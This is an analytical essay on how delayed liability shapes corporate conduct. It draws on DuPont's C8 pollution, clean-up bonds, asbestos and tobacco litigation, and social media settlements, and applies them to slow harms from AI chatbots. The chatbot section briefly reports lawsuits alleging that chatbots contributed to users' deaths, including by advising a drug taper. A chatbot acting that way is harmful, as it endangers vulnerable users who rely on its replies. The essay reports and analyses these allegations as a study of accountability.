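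If every payment had come ten years sooner, the penalties would have been worth $255 million and the threshold would have fallen to 7.4%. If every payment had come twenty years sooner, the penalties would have been worth about $650 million and the threshold would have fallen to about 3%. (The article gives $746 million for the twenty-year case, but that figure doesn't match its own discount rate.) So a shorter delay could have made the incinerator worth buying even for executives who thought they would probably get away with it.

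DuPont made the delay longer. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". This lengthened the attribution lag, and an independent panel did not confirm C8's links to six diseases until 2012. The payment lag then delayed the main settlement until 2017. By the time the press took an interest, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or moved on, and the coverage did not mention them.

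DuPont was more careful with its workers than with the plant's neighbours. After two of seven babies born to women who worked with C8 had defects of the eyes or nostrils, it moved its female workers out of the unit. It also set exposure limits for employees, and executives at the 1984 meeting heard that the plant was meeting those limits. The memo contains no similar assurance about the neighbours. DuPont may have taken more care with workers because they were exposed to more C8, but an injury to an employee would also have been much easier to trace to the company.

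The DuPont case can't show how often managers choose to pollute. It covers one company, whose files are public because it was sued, and a firm that installed the incinerator would have left no such archive. Shapira and Zingales picked DuPont because it was large, well respected and known for long-term thinking. Theories of reputation would predict good behavior from such a company.

### Clean-up bonds

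Shapira and Zingales suggest that courts add compound interest to damages so that companies no longer gain by stalling. But interest doesn't help victims if the company has no money left, a problem that bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet raises about oilfield pollution in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

A clean-up bond deals with this by securing the money before any harm occurs. Suppose plugging an oil well safely will cost $50,000 when it runs dry in twenty years. Without a bond, the owners can take out the profits, let the company go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. If the company must deposit $50,000 before it drills, and gets the money back only once an inspector confirms that it has plugged the well, the owners save nothing by walking away. Instead of making a deposit, the company can usually pay a yearly premium to an insurer, which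 promises to cover the cost if the company does not.

In 2001, Texas tightened its rules by requiring oil and gas producers to buy coverage for environmental damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. Boomhower (2019) studied the results in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, using the state's administrative records. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the study compared small producers with large ones. If small firms had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, they should have had to change the most.

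Boomhower found substantially better environmental outcomes and lower production among small firms. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost drilling, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. The improvement therefore came at least partly from a change in who was drilling, and individual companies may not have become much more careful. Small and large producers are also an imperfect comparison because they differ in other ways, such as how they respond to oil prices.

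A bond works only if it is large enough. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that in Texas the size of the bond depends on how many wells a company has. It describes a wave of abandoned wells after 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in one year. The director of Commission Shift, a group that monitors the state's oil regulator, expected taxpayers to pay for plugging the wells. This happened even though engineers know how to plug a well and can estimate the price.

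A bond for an AI model would be much harder to set. Every firm in these studies was dealing with physical pollution, and even when the amount of damage was uncertain, people knew what kind of damage to look for. If a chatbot gradually made its users worse at judging evidence, there would be no equivalent of plugging the well, so a regulator would not know how much money to require or when to return it. The studies give good reason to think that AI companies would also respond to a change in who pays, but they do not show how large the bond should be.

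Simkovic (2018) argues in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* that when a risk is new, typically only people in the industry notice the near misses and small losses. Insurance becomes practical later, once the risk is familiar enough to measure. Until then, limited liability acts as free insurance for investors.

A regulator could still set the bond at a round number, say $500 million for each leading model. In Shavell's formula, this would raise *y*, the assets that victims can reach, and so strengthen the incentive to prevent harms that a court could trace to the model. It would do little about cumulative harm, because if nobody can prove a claim, the company eventually gets its whole deposit back. A catastrophe could cost far more than the bond. A bond that a large developer would hardly notice could also keep a small one out of the market.

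Simkovic proposes a charge that needs no initial damage estimate. Companies would either pay a fee for limited liability or give it up. Those that considered their work dangerous would be more likely to pay, so if most firms in an industry paid, regulators would learn that insiders were worried and could raise the fee or investigate. The scheme relies on firms choosing honestly, which they have reason to do if any later regulation falls on the whole industry and not on them individually. That condition would be hard to meet among the most advanced AI developers, because there are so few of them that each would know paying the fee drew regulators' attention to itself.

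## Asbestos and tobacco as case histories

DuPont's files cover one chemical at one plant. Asbestos and cigarettes killed far more people, and both histories run from the first medical warnings to payments of billions of dollars. In each industry, managers knew of the danger more than forty years before their companies paid on that scale. Asbestos claims drove dozens of companies into bankruptcy, while the large cigarette makers survived and passed much of the cost on to smokers.

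### The wait for asbestos disease

Asbestos is a mineral with tough, fire-resistant fibres that manufacturers put into insulation, roofing, pipes and brake linings. Workers who handle it breathe in the dust, and many of the fibres lodge in their lungs. Calhoun and Hiller, in *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (1988), describe the three most common diseases this causes. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, generally develops over 10 to 30 years. Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 30 years after the first exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes 20 to 40 years to appear and then kills quickly. About eleven million Americans breathed asbestos dust at work, and most of the heaviest exposure happened in shipyards during the Second World War.

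This manifestation lag misled researchers as well as workers. The federal appeals court ruling in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp* (Fifth Circuit, 1973) describes a 1945 survey that found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers in US Navy shipyards and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose asbestosis until ten to twenty years after exposure begins. The researchers had counted the cases correctly but looked too soon, as would anyone who declared a new product safe after following its users for two years.

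Calhoun and Hiller date the first reported case of asbestosis to England in 1906, although the Fifth Circuit's account of the disease starts with a case from 1924. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after 1918, and a foreman at a Massachusetts asbestos plant filed the first official US compensation claim in 1927. Refusing coverage protected the insurers, but it did not make manufacturers pay anything for exposing workers to the dust.

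### What Johns-Manville knew

Johns-Manville dominated many American asbestos markets. In 1935 its general counsel, Vandiver Brown, wrote to Sumner Simpson, the president of the second-largest producer, that their interests were best served if asbestosis received "the minimum of publicity". The companies repeatedly kept adverse findings out of the trade journal their customers read. They also paid for research at the Saranac Laboratories in New York State, under an agreement that let the funders decide whether to publish the results. Calhoun and Hiller report that company doctors did not tell affected workers about signs of disease, and that one plant's outside physician reportedly did not know until 1972 that the plant used asbestos.

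Secrecy lengthened the attribution lag. Most compensation claims were settled privately, and only one lawsuit reached an appeals court before 1970. The dispute over the science effectively ended in 1964, when Irving Selikoff of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine began publishing studies that established the danger. Johns-Manville put health warnings on its asbestos products the same year. By then, Calhoun and Hiller point out, no change in the company's operations could have undone most of the damage for which it later faced claims, because the workers had already inhaled the fibres. Liability could have prevented those injuries only if managers had acted to avoid claims they expected decades later.

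Johns-Manville eventually agreed to set up a fund that expected to pay victims up to $3 billion. If the whole amount had fallen due in 1988, its value in 1935 would have been about $226 million at a discount rate of 5%, $19 million at 10% and $1.8 million at 15%. The company's yearly sales were about $40 million in 1925. A manager in 1935 who was certain of the bill should therefore have regarded it as a threat to the company's existence at a rate of 5%, but as a modest expense at 15%. Nobody could have been certain at the time, partly because the law gave manufacturers good reason to think that most victims would never be able to sue.

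### Starting the clock at discovery

A statute of limitations gives an injured person a fixed time to sue, often two or three years. In 1936 New York's highest court dismissed a worker's claim over a lung disease because it considered the injury complete when he inhaled the dust. Cantrell, in *Asbestosis Amendment to the Occupational Diseases Act* (1986), calls laws that start the time limit at exposure "occurrence" statutes. Under these statutes, the deadline for an asbestosis claim passes years before the victim has symptoms.

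Courts gradually replaced this approach with the discovery rule, under which the time limit for suing starts when victims discover the disease or could have done so with reasonable care. Much of the reasoning came from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). Tom Urie, a fireman on steam locomotives, had breathed silica dust since about 1910 and became too ill to work in 1940. He sued the following year under a law with a three-year limit. The railroad argued that he must have contracted silicosis, a lung disease similar to asbestosis, long before 1938 and had therefore sued too late.

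The Court also considered whether each breath of dust was a separate wrong, which would have limited Urie's recovery to the damage from his last eighteen months at work. It rejected both arguments. The railroad's argument would have required him to diagnose his illness before he felt it. Treating each breath as a separate wrong would have left a worker with nothing if he had changed jobs more than three years before learning that he was ill. The Court reasoned that deadlines normally run from when people have notice that their rights have been violated, and that Congress could not have meant to penalise "blameless ignorance".

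Borel first applied the rule to an asbestos case, and Cantrell counted at least 34 jurisdictions that had used some form of it for slow diseases by the mid-1980s. The change came too late for a man named Bunker, who worked with asbestos in Indiana from February 1949 to November 1950 and was diagnosed with asbestosis in 1976. The state's industrial board rejected his claim because his disability had not arisen within three years of his last exposure, and the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the decision. In 1985 the legislature extended the period to twenty years for future exposures, which would still have been too short for Bunker because his diagnosis came almost twenty-six years after his last exposure.

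The discovery rule also created a problem for people with mild injuries. Under traditional law, a victim can bring only one claim for one wrong. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a report by the American research institute RAND, explains that a worker who learned he had seemingly harmless scars around his lungs had to sue promptly or lose his rights, but by suing he might give up any claim for a cancer that appeared later. Many states now allow a second lawsuit if cancer develops. Some courts instead keep a register where people can file a claim that stays inactive until they become ill.

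In terms of Shavell's formula, the discovery rule raises *q*, the chance that victims sue, but it does not shorten the wait.

### Borel and the Manville bankruptcy

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 until 1969. He knew the dust was unpleasant and bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. In 1964 a doctor noticed that his X-rays were cloudy, and in 1969 a biopsy revealed asbestosis. Surgeons removed his right lung the next year after finding mesothelioma, and he died before the trial. The jury held several manufacturers strictly liable, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in September 1973. ELR's summary, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), explains that the manufacturers had not tested their products for harmful effects or used scientific knowledge that had been public for over thirty years.

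Thousands of lawsuits followed. Johns-Manville received 159 new ones in 1976 and 792 in 1978. Its insurers refused to renew its policies in 1976. In 1977 a plaintiffs' lawyer found Simpson's correspondence, which made it much harder for the company to argue that nobody had known enough to warn workers before 1964. By 1981 the average award was $16,000 per claim, but the company was spending $23,400 per claim on its defence, according to Calhoun and Hiller.

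In August 1982 the company, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy with assets of about $2.3 billion. It was still solvent and profitable, but a 1978 reform of US bankruptcy law had removed any requirement that a company be insolvent to file. The filing immediately froze every claim. Critics accused Manville of escaping its responsibilities. Calhoun and Hiller defend the bankruptcy as a way to balance the interests of people already ill against those of people who would become ill later, since the early claimants might otherwise have used up the money.

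The court approved the reorganisation in December 1986. A trust took over the health claims and was expected to pay out $2.5–3 billion, while the company became immune from further asbestos injury suits. The money came from insurance, bonds, cash and a fifth of future profits, and the trust also received at least half of the company's shares. Existing shareholders' stakes were diluted by 94%. A court-appointed representative had negotiated for future victims, and the court used disease statistics to estimate how much the trust would need.

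Asbestos injuries are hard to forecast. RAND compares forecasts of American deaths from asbestos-related cancer between 1985 and 2009, including one of about 229,000 and another of about 40,000. The higher forecast matched the recorded number of mesothelioma cases well, but asbestos-related cases of other cancers are much harder to count because those cancers have several causes. Doctors had studied asbestos for sixty years or more when these forecasts were made, so an insurer forecasting injuries from a new technology should expect to do worse.

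### Who paid for asbestos, and who received the money

By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the US, and RAND estimates that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. The next table shows where the money went.

| Use of the money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' legal and other costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' legal and other costs | $19 billion | 27% |
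| Compensation that reached claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

The $30 billion averages about $41,000 per claimant, but claims varied widely. Over 90% of new claims in the late 1990s involved diseases other than cancer, and most of those claimants probably had no disability yet. Many bankruptcy trusts also pay only a small fraction of a claim's agreed value.

At least 73 companies with substantial numbers of asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. About half did so after 1999, more than sixty years after Brown's letter. When their original targets went bankrupt, plaintiffs' lawyers looked for other companies to sue. By 2002 they had named at least 8,400 defendants, including food and paper companies where workers had never handled asbestos directly. RAND worries that this weakens deterrence, because if a company may have to pay heavily for a minor role, its managers may conclude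 that their own conduct makes little difference.

The people who had made the decisions largely did not bear the costs. By 1982 the managers of the 1930s had retired or died. Manville's stock belonged mostly to institutions, including pension funds. RAND cites an estimate that asbestos bankruptcies up to September 2002 had eliminated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs.

The economist Michelle White, quoted in Econlib (2004), expected managers to learn little from this. She argued that if a dangerous material raises profits for twenty years or more, managers are likely to ignore its later costs. The asbestos letters fit her argument but do not prove that managers discounted the future. Brown and Simpson may equally have thought they would never have to pay.

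### Tobacco's four decades of victories

Cigarette smokers, too, typically develop lung cancer decades after they start. *Polonium and Lung Cancer* reports that the disease was once rare, with only 140 registered cases worldwide in 1889, and that a researcher named Adler first suggested tobacco as a cause in 1912. Solid evidence came in 1950, when American and British researchers found far more heavy smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. According to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, the tobacco industry began working to discredit such findings almost immediately.

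In January 1954 the leading cigarette companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of American newspapers. They said they did not believe their products were injurious, and promised to fund research into smoking and health. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do this, but *Harmful Marketing* says its real function was to cast doubt on the evidence. In 1953 a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds had reviewed the medical literature for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Outsiders learned little about such documents for forty years. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on the industry's internal files to 1995 and reports that the companies had known their products were addictive and caused cancer.

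The government accepted the link much sooner. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* quotes Leroy Burney, the US Surgeon General, who in 1957 called excessive smoking a cause of lung cancer. By 1959 he called smoking a principal factor in the disease's increase. So the attribution lag was fairly short, at least outside the courtroom, and most of the delay came afterwards.

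Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies paid them almost nothing. The companies fought each case at great expense instead of settling, arguing both that science had not proved smoking caused disease and that smokers knew the risks and had chosen to take them. Health warnings, which appeared on American packs in 1966, strengthened the second argument. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award in 1990, and the family dropped the case two years later. Grady Carter, a Florida smoker with lung cancer, won $750,000 in 1996, but appeals delayed payment until 2001.

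State governments succeeded against the tobacco industry where individual smokers had failed. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases, and other states followed. The companies could not argue that a state had chosen to take the risk of smoking. A state could also use statistics to show how much smoking had added to its medical bills, without proving what had made any particular patient ill. Four states settled separately in 1997 and 1998 for about $40 billion in total.

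The other 46 states joined the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 with the four largest cigarette makers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to continue yearly payments indefinitely. The main yearly payment, before adjustments for inflation and sales, rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018. If the $206 billion had come in equal instalments from 1999, it would have been worth about $1.1 billion in 1954 at a discount rate of 10%, or roughly half a cent per dollar paid.

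A separate federal case shows how long a company can delay a remedy even after losing in court. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* recounts that the Department of Justice sued the industry for fraud in 1999. A judge ordered the companies in 2006 to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking, but after further appeals the advertisements did not appear on television and in newspapers until November 2017, almost 64 years after the 1954 statement.

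| Event | Asbestos | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| First scientific warning | 1906 | 1912; solid evidence in 1950 |
| Clear evidence of company knowledge | By 1935 | By 1953 |
| First claim in the US | 1927, for workers' compensation | 1954 |
| First major victory for a victim that survived appeal | 1973 | 1996 verdict, paid in 2001 |
| First agreement to pay billions | 1986 | 1997 |

In both industries, companies privately knew of the danger and worked to delay public acceptance of it, so ignorance cannot explain most of the time between the first warnings and the payments. But as with DuPont, researchers know these cases well because lawsuits brought out the documents, so the cases do not show how common such conduct is.

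### Why cigarette makers could pass on the cost

The Master Settlement ties each company's payments largely to its current cigarette sales, so the payments work much like a tax on each pack. Companies can usually pass on to customers a large part of a tax that falls on all of them. Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement. Americans were then buying about 23 billion packs a year, so $206 billion over 25 years came to roughly 35 cents a pack. The companies sold fewer cigarettes at the higher price, but many smokers kept buying because they were addicted. Smaller rivals outside the agreement might have undercut the companies, so the settling states passed laws requiring those rivals to set money aside for future claims.

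Asbestos companies owed money for products they had sold decades earlier, even if they had since stopped selling asbestos. If a company raised its prices, customers could buy glass-fibre insulation from a competitor with no such debt. In the late 1970s Manville helped draft a federal bill, which Congress never voted on, that would have required companies to pay into a compensation fund in proportion to their sales fifteen years before. Calhoun and Hiller observe that this would have made Manville's costs predictable but given it no incentive to reduce dust levels, because its contribution would not have depended on its workers' health.

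The settlement also gave the states some reason to keep cigarette companies in business, because the companies pay them every year. Dying claimants in asbestos cases, by contrast, have little reason to care whether an asbestos company survives.

The financial historians Dimson, Marsh and Staunton calculated that American tobacco shares returned 14.6% a year from 1900 to 2014, compared with 9.6% for the American stock market. With dividends reinvested, a dollar put into tobacco shares in 1900 would have grown to about $6.3 million, compared with about $38,000 for a dollar put into the market.

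Some of tobacco's extra return may have been compensation for the risk of lawsuits, which investors had recognized. If investors fear lawsuits, they pay less for the shares, and those who buy at the low price earn high returns when the lawsuits turn out to be less costly than expected. Even if so, the penalties were too small or too late to make cigarettes a bad investment.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

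Both products caused diseases that a doctor could identify in a particular person. Mesothelioma is especially easy to trace to its source because, according to RAND, asbestos is its only known cause. Lung cancer has several causes, but researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers, and the disease had been rare enough for its increase to stand out. Epistemic erosion from AI would not produce a tumour or have an agreed date of injury. If nearly everyone used AI systems, researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group.

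It is also unclear whether the states' way of avoiding individual proof would help. Mississippi did not have to show which cigarettes had harmed which patient, but it did have hospital bills. A state that sued over its citizens' declining judgement would need a comparable measure of loss. The tobacco precedent seems more useful for delayed harm to individuals, such as emotional dependence that contributes to depression, because clinicians can diagnose depression and health systems can count what they spend on treating it.

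AI companies have much better records of exposure than the asbestos makers had. Borel worked at numerous sites with several manufacturers' products, and the Fifth Circuit considered it practically impossible to determine which exposure had caused his disease. A chatbot company's logs can record which model a person used, when, and what the model wrote. Researchers who could link these logs to later medical records might find in a few years the kind of pattern that took decades to establish for asbestos. But the company usually controls the logs, much as the asbestos makers controlled the Saranac results. It may also have legitimate privacy reasons to delete them before a slow harm appears.

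Calhoun and Hiller argue that collecting and publishing data matters more than punishment for preventing injuries that develop slowly. They add that the threat of lawsuits can make managers withhold information. On their view, heavier liability for AI developers could backfire unless outsiders also had a right to see the evidence.

Frequent product changes are another difficulty. Cigarette companies responded to health concerns with filtered and low-tar brands, and the judge in the federal case later ordered them to admit that low-tar cigarettes were not significantly less harmful. AI developers replace their models far more often. A new model may well fix the fault in the old one, but researchers would need time to check, and by then the developer might have released another version.

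The asbestos bankruptcies give a far-sighted AI company a strong reason to take late claims seriously. In 1936, a lawyer could have accurately told an asbestos maker that New York's deadline for suing would defeat most future claims over dust. Courts and legislatures later changed the rules, and the companies paid for conduct that had seemed legally safe. The current difficulty of proving that an AI system caused an injury is therefore weak protection against a lawsuit in 2050.

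The tobacco case suggests an easier outcome for an AI developer. If every major developer eventually had to pay a charge on current use, each could recover much of it by raising prices. That would be harder than it was for cigarette makers if users could switch to free models or to foreign ones exempt from the charge. A developer that alone had to pay for harm from its old models would, much like Manville, have competitors that owed nothing.

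## Lawsuits over social media and chatbots

American families and state governments have sued social media companies, and more recently the makers of chatbots, over damage to mental health. Most of these cases concern injuries that appeared within months or a few years of use, but some of the newest complaints also allege a slower loss of the ability to think critically.

### How the social media cases reached court

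The states that sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, objected to infinite scrolling, constant notifications, visible counts of "likes" and personalised recommendations, according to Anadolu Agency. Some of these features were years old when the states sued. Facebook added its like button in 2009, and Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a personalised one in 2016.

Meta's own researchers studied Instagram's effects on teenagers in 2019 and 2020. They wrote on one slide that it made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, although Meta later objected that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems. The Wall Street Journal revealed the research in 2021. State attorneys general began a joint investigation that year, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office. Arab News reports that 29 states sued in 2023, accusing Meta of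 deliberately designing features that addict children. Meta denied this and argued that social media addiction was not a formally recognised psychiatric condition.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman, K.G.M., for harm she suffered from Instagram and YouTube. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that she joined Instagram at nine and had anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers based the case on the platforms' design rather than the posts she had seen, because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

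Meta was making about $165 million in profit a day, so the entire award was less than an hour's profit. The number of similar claims is a bigger threat. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* counts roughly 3,000 lawsuits in the federal proceeding that groups such cases together. If each one won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion. That figure only illustrates the scale, since the plaintiffs include school districts and states whose losses are quite different from hers.

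### What Meta agreed to pay

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with 48 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, of which it owes $12.7 billion regardless of what its competitors do. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) puts the maximum at $17.1 billion and calls the agreement the largest state consumer-protection settlement with a single company apart from the tobacco deals of the 1990s.

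The full $18 billion is about one month of revenue for Meta, which took in $201 billion in 2025. The four states at the trial would probably have sought close to $200 billion in penalties on their own. Meta's shares rose by as much as 4% on the day of the settlement and closed about 1% higher.

If Meta pays the $12.7 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, each will be $1.27 billion, or a little over two days of its 2025 revenue. At a discount rate of 10%, with the first instalment due after a year, the payments were worth about $7.8 billion when Meta settled. Discounted to ten years earlier, when Instagram was introducing its personalised feed, they were worth about $3.0 billion. Meta's yearly revenue was then only about $28 billion, so a manager certain of the bill would still have considered it substantial. But nobody in 2016 could have been certain of it, and the manager would also have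 had to weigh it against the advertising revenue the feed was likely to bring in.

Under accounting rules, the cost affects reported profits sooner than the payment schedule suggests. Meta (2026) told investors to expect a legal charge of about $10 billion in that quarter's accounts. In July, Meta (2026) had forecast total expenses of $165–169 billion for the year. Managers who care about reported profits therefore see most of a settlement deducted as soon as the company signs it, even if the company pays over a decade, but they see no comparable deduction in the years when they are designing the product.

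The share price may have risen because investors thought the settlement was cheap, but the rise doesn't show that they had ignored the risk. As with tobacco shares, fear of a larger penalty may already have lowered the price, and one day's change isn't enough to work out by how much.

### What Meta agreed to change

The settlement also changes the apps for users under 18 in the participating states and territories. The table compares the features that the states challenged with the new terms.

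| Contested feature | New terms for teenagers |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | No direct restriction |
| Constant notifications | Meta mutes most of them at night and during school hours |
| Visible like counts | Meta hides them by default |
| Personalised recommendations | They remain, but a teenager can choose a chronological feed |

Teenagers will also have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram unless a parent agrees to lift it, and Meta will block most parts of both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Because these limits apply by default, they are likely to affect more teenagers than Meta's earlier optional limit, which only 1.1% of teenage users had used, according to an internal document cited at the K.G.M. trial. Meta could therefore lose advertising revenue in addition to what it pays the states. But it has initially committed to the two limits for only five years,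 and it can still personalise feeds and target advertising.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who thinks the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta must also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. If the foundation can publish its findings, it may do more than the audits to shorten the attribution lag for the next harm.

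Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and pay matching sums. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is plausible and also explains why a company might hesitate to restrict its own product alone. But the arrangement gives the states a financial reason to press Meta's terms on its competitors. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for the arrangement. A month later, TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama, paying $116.2 million at once and promising another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

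Individuals and school districts can still sue. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school-district case in May 2026. *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date of the next trial. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubts that the states' settlement will stop the flow of cases against Meta.

### From a death to a chatbot lawsuit

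The first prominent chatbot cases concerned Character.AI, an app on which users role-play with fictional characters. Families then began suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In each case below, relatives or estate representatives allege that a chatbot contributed to a death.

| Person who died | Product | Death | First suit | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | November 2023 | September 2025 | Reportedly settled |
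| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settled |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | April 2025 | August 2025 | Pending |
| Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | ChatGPT | August 2025 | December 2025 | Separate suits pending for each |
| Wan Bowen, 31 | ChatGPT | February 2026 | October 2026 | Pending |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | April 2026 | October 2026 | Pending |

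The gap between death and lawsuit ranges from about four months to just under two years, whereas asbestos victims often waited decades even to fall ill. Chatbots also leave a written record that relatives can find on a phone or computer. Wan, who had epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that *The New York Times* found at least 158 messages in which she expressed concern about the reduction.

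A lawsuit filed quickly may not lead to a quick judgment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the Setzer family's main claims to proceed, but Character.AI and its partner Google settled before the court ruled on them. The Nation reports that they also settled the Peralta case, whereas Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, counts only one Character.AI settlement. The companies did not disclose the terms, so other developers and their insurers cannot tell what such a death is likely to cost.

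The cases against OpenAI are still at an early stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a November 2025 motion covering eight of them, including five over deaths. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases so that one judge could manage them. The organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) has since filed more, and expects them to join the group. No jury appears to have decided a chatbot death case yet.

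OpenAI denies responsibility, and in the Raine case it blames the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. It also describes ChatGPT as a service, and traditional product liability covers only products. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the judge in the Setzer case treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Appeals courts may take years to settle it.

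The companies changed their products before any verdict. Character.AI and OpenAI both introduced parental controls after families sued, and OpenAI assembled a panel of health experts. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the cases, less than two years after releasing it. The lawsuits probably contributed to at least some of these changes, but the companies also faced bad publicity and political pressure at the time. The changes fit the expectation that companies respond faster when people can quickly connect a harm to a product.

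### Proving that people have lost critical thinking skills

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint deals largely with violence, suicide and addiction, but a passage quoted in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman in test of who is liable* (Jacobs) also alleges that "users have lost critical thinking skills". Eight more states sued on 14 October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists harm to critical thinking among their complaints too.

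Suppose an accountant claims that three years of using ChatGPT have made her worse at spotting a bad argument. She would need evidence of her earlier ability, and few people have taken a suitable test. She would then have to show that ChatGPT caused the decline, rather than ageing, stress, social media or another company's chatbot. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would help only if the two groups were similar to begin with, and people who dislike working through arguments may be more likely to use a chatbot for it. Experiments on how chatbot use affects skills could supply some of this evidence, but an average effect would not prove that ChatGPT caused her own decline.

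Even with that proof, a court might not recognise her loss as an injury. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a gambling company had addicted its customers, because it held that the state's product liability law requires physical injury. Under the same rule, a court would dismiss the accountant's claim without considering the scientific evidence. If her case went ahead, she would still have to put a monetary value on her loss. She might try to show lost earnings, but her employer may not have noticed any change.

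A state has an easier route because consumer-protection laws often let it seek penalties for deceptive statements without proving what each customer lost. The main allegation in the October suits is that OpenAI falsely told the public its products were safe. Florida might rely on evidence about users in general, much as the states relied on statistics in their tobacco suits. Florida would still have to show that the harm was real, or at least that OpenAI had good reason to suspect harm when it said its products were safe. An internal study would be valuable evidence, as Meta's research was.

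If Florida wins or settles, the outcome may reveal little about how courts treat cumulative harm. A jury could accept the claims about suicide and reject the one about critical thinking, and a settlement would probably resolve all the claims for a single sum. OpenAI might then never learn how much, if anything, it had paid for the slow harm, so it would have little guidance on how much to spend on preventing it.

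### The doubts about a tobacco-style outcome

John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology at Northeastern University, doubts the comparison many commentators have made between the technology cases and tobacco litigation. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, he points out that it is difficult to prove how a particular technology harmed a particular person, and says he would be surprised if a series of major cases reshaped the industry.

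The social media cases are the best evidence against his argument. Many things affect a teenager's mental health, yet the Los Angeles jury accepted that the platforms' design had contributed to K.G.M.'s problems. Tobacco companies won in court for decades before the states sued them, whereas states are already suing OpenAI within four years of ChatGPT's release. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) adds that courts have rejected attempts to use Section 230 to protect chatbots, whose makers cannot easily claim that the harmful words came from another user.

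These replies are strongest for deaths and acute crises, where a court can read what the chatbot wrote in the preceding days, and much weaker for a gradual loss of judgement, which has no obvious final conversation. The social media cases could also become a weaker precedent, because the $6 million verdict may not survive appeal and Meta's settlement left the states' claims undecided. On present evidence, large settlements over suicides linked to chatbots seem quite possible, but Wihbey's objection still holds for most slow or cumulative harms.

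### Europe's deadlines for slow injuries

The European Union is changing its rules on how long victims have to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Older products remain under rules from 1985, which bar claims ten years after the product went on the market, with no extension for injuries that are slow to appear.

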